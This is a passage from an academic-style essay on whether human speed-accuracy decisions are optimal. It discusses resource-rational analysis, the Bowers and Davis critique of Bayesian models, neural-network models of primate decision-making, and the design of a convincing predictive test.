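This method can predict how behaviour should change when time becomes more valuable, which a threshold fitted to a single condition cannot do. It also points researchers to limits they can investigate, such as a poor sense of time. Lieder and Griffiths don't expect people's strategies to be perfectly resource-rational, and in their reply to commentaries they call the approach a methodological advance.

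A match with human times is weaker evidence of rationality if researchers reached it by revising the model's limits after each failure while keeping the assumption of optimality. Such a match can't show that the assumption is true. It shows that an optimal mechanism with those limits resembles people, which may be valuable, particularly if independent experiments confirm the limits.

Any claim that people are optimal must also explain how they became so. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem of evolving resource-rational minds, in a general form, is intractable, meaning no realistic amount of computation could reliably solve it. This is a serious objection to assuming that evolution has optimised the mind as a whole. It matters less for a single threshold, which people can adjust by trial and error, as the trained participants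 in Balci and colleagues' study apparently did.

In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison proposed giving up the emphasis on optimality. They reviewed eight kinds of suboptimal perceptual decision, including poor trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and recommended detailed observer models that explain behaviour across many tasks, whether or not it is optimal. The research on excess caution supports their case, because knowing that people's thresholds are too high is less informative than knowing whether the cause is habit, a dislike of errors or a poor sense of time.

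The optimal threshold is still useful in such research, because researchers need it to show that people are too cautious and by how much. An observer model also has to explain why people raise their thresholds when the waits get longer. Rahnev and Denison's proposal works best if researchers keep calculating the optimum as a reference point but stop treating closeness to it as the main result.

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a harsher criticism in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They disputed the claim that minds combine prior beliefs with evidence in a nearly optimal way. They argued that researchers can change their assumptions about beliefs, evidence and goals until a model fits, and that such models rarely predict data better than simpler alternatives. They also objected to deriving psychological theories from what a mind ought to do, because biology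 and evolutionary history also constrain how minds work.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* (2012) that their critics, Bowers and Davis, had misunderstood what these models are for and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. The reply is a fair defence of a research programme, which can be productive even if people are far from optimal. But it doesn't support any particular claim of optimality, and Bowers and Davis's demand for comparison with simpler models applies to networks with a time penalty, where the obvious simpler model is one with a confidence threshold.

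Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argue in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Ask "Why" Questions of Minds and Brains* (2023) that if a human trait appears in networks optimised for a certain task, the demands of that task may explain why people have the trait. For example, people are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to recognise faces have the same weakness, while networks trained only to recognise objects do not. This suggests that the weakness comes from specialising in upright faces.

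Wispinski and colleagues applied this approach to decisions and concluded that noisy surroundings and recurrence were critical to producing primate-like decision-making. They name only those two factors, so their results don't establish that a time penalty was necessary. Showing that would require a network without the penalty to fail where one with it succeeds.

### What a convincing test would require

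Researchers would first fix every parameter that could be tuned. They could measure each person's non-decision time separately, as Stine and colleagues did, and set the network's noise from people's accuracy when the experimenter controls the viewing time. They could calculate the time cost from the payments and waits in the task. If they have to estimate it from behaviour, they should use only one condition and calculate the time cost in the others from that estimate.

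The network would then have to predict the full distributions of response times for correct responses and errors in a new condition, at each level of difficulty, before anyone looked at the human results. The prediction would need to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that people will slow down by 90 milliseconds, with the slow end of the distribution moving about twice as far as the fast end. Predicting only that people will slow down is too easy.

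Rival models should make their predictions under the same rules. The most important rivals are a network that stops at a fixed confidence and one that carries over people's old threshold unchanged. Stine and colleagues' simulations suggest that the experiment would need thousands of trials to distinguish some mechanisms. Preferably, each person would complete that many, because combining fast and slow people changes the shape of the distribution of reaction times.

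It would also help if the modellers didn't know the answers. Smith and Lilburn describe a study by Gilles Dutilh and colleagues in which 17 teams received 14 pairs of data sets from the random-dot task. From reaction times and accuracy alone, the teams had to infer whether the experimenter had changed the difficulty, the instructions about speed, or how often each answer was correct. The full diffusion model was right 73% of the time. Many of its mistakes were reports of changes in non-decision time that the experimenter had not intended. When those were not counted, the best team was right 93% of the time.

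Smith and Lilburn suspect that the dots caused some of these mistakes. The visual system seems to take about 400 milliseconds to build up a full impression of the motion, but the usual model assumes that evidence arrives at full strength from the start. A network that reads each frame perfectly from the start could fail to match human times for the same reason, even if people stop at the right time. The test should therefore include a second task with a different kind of stimulus.
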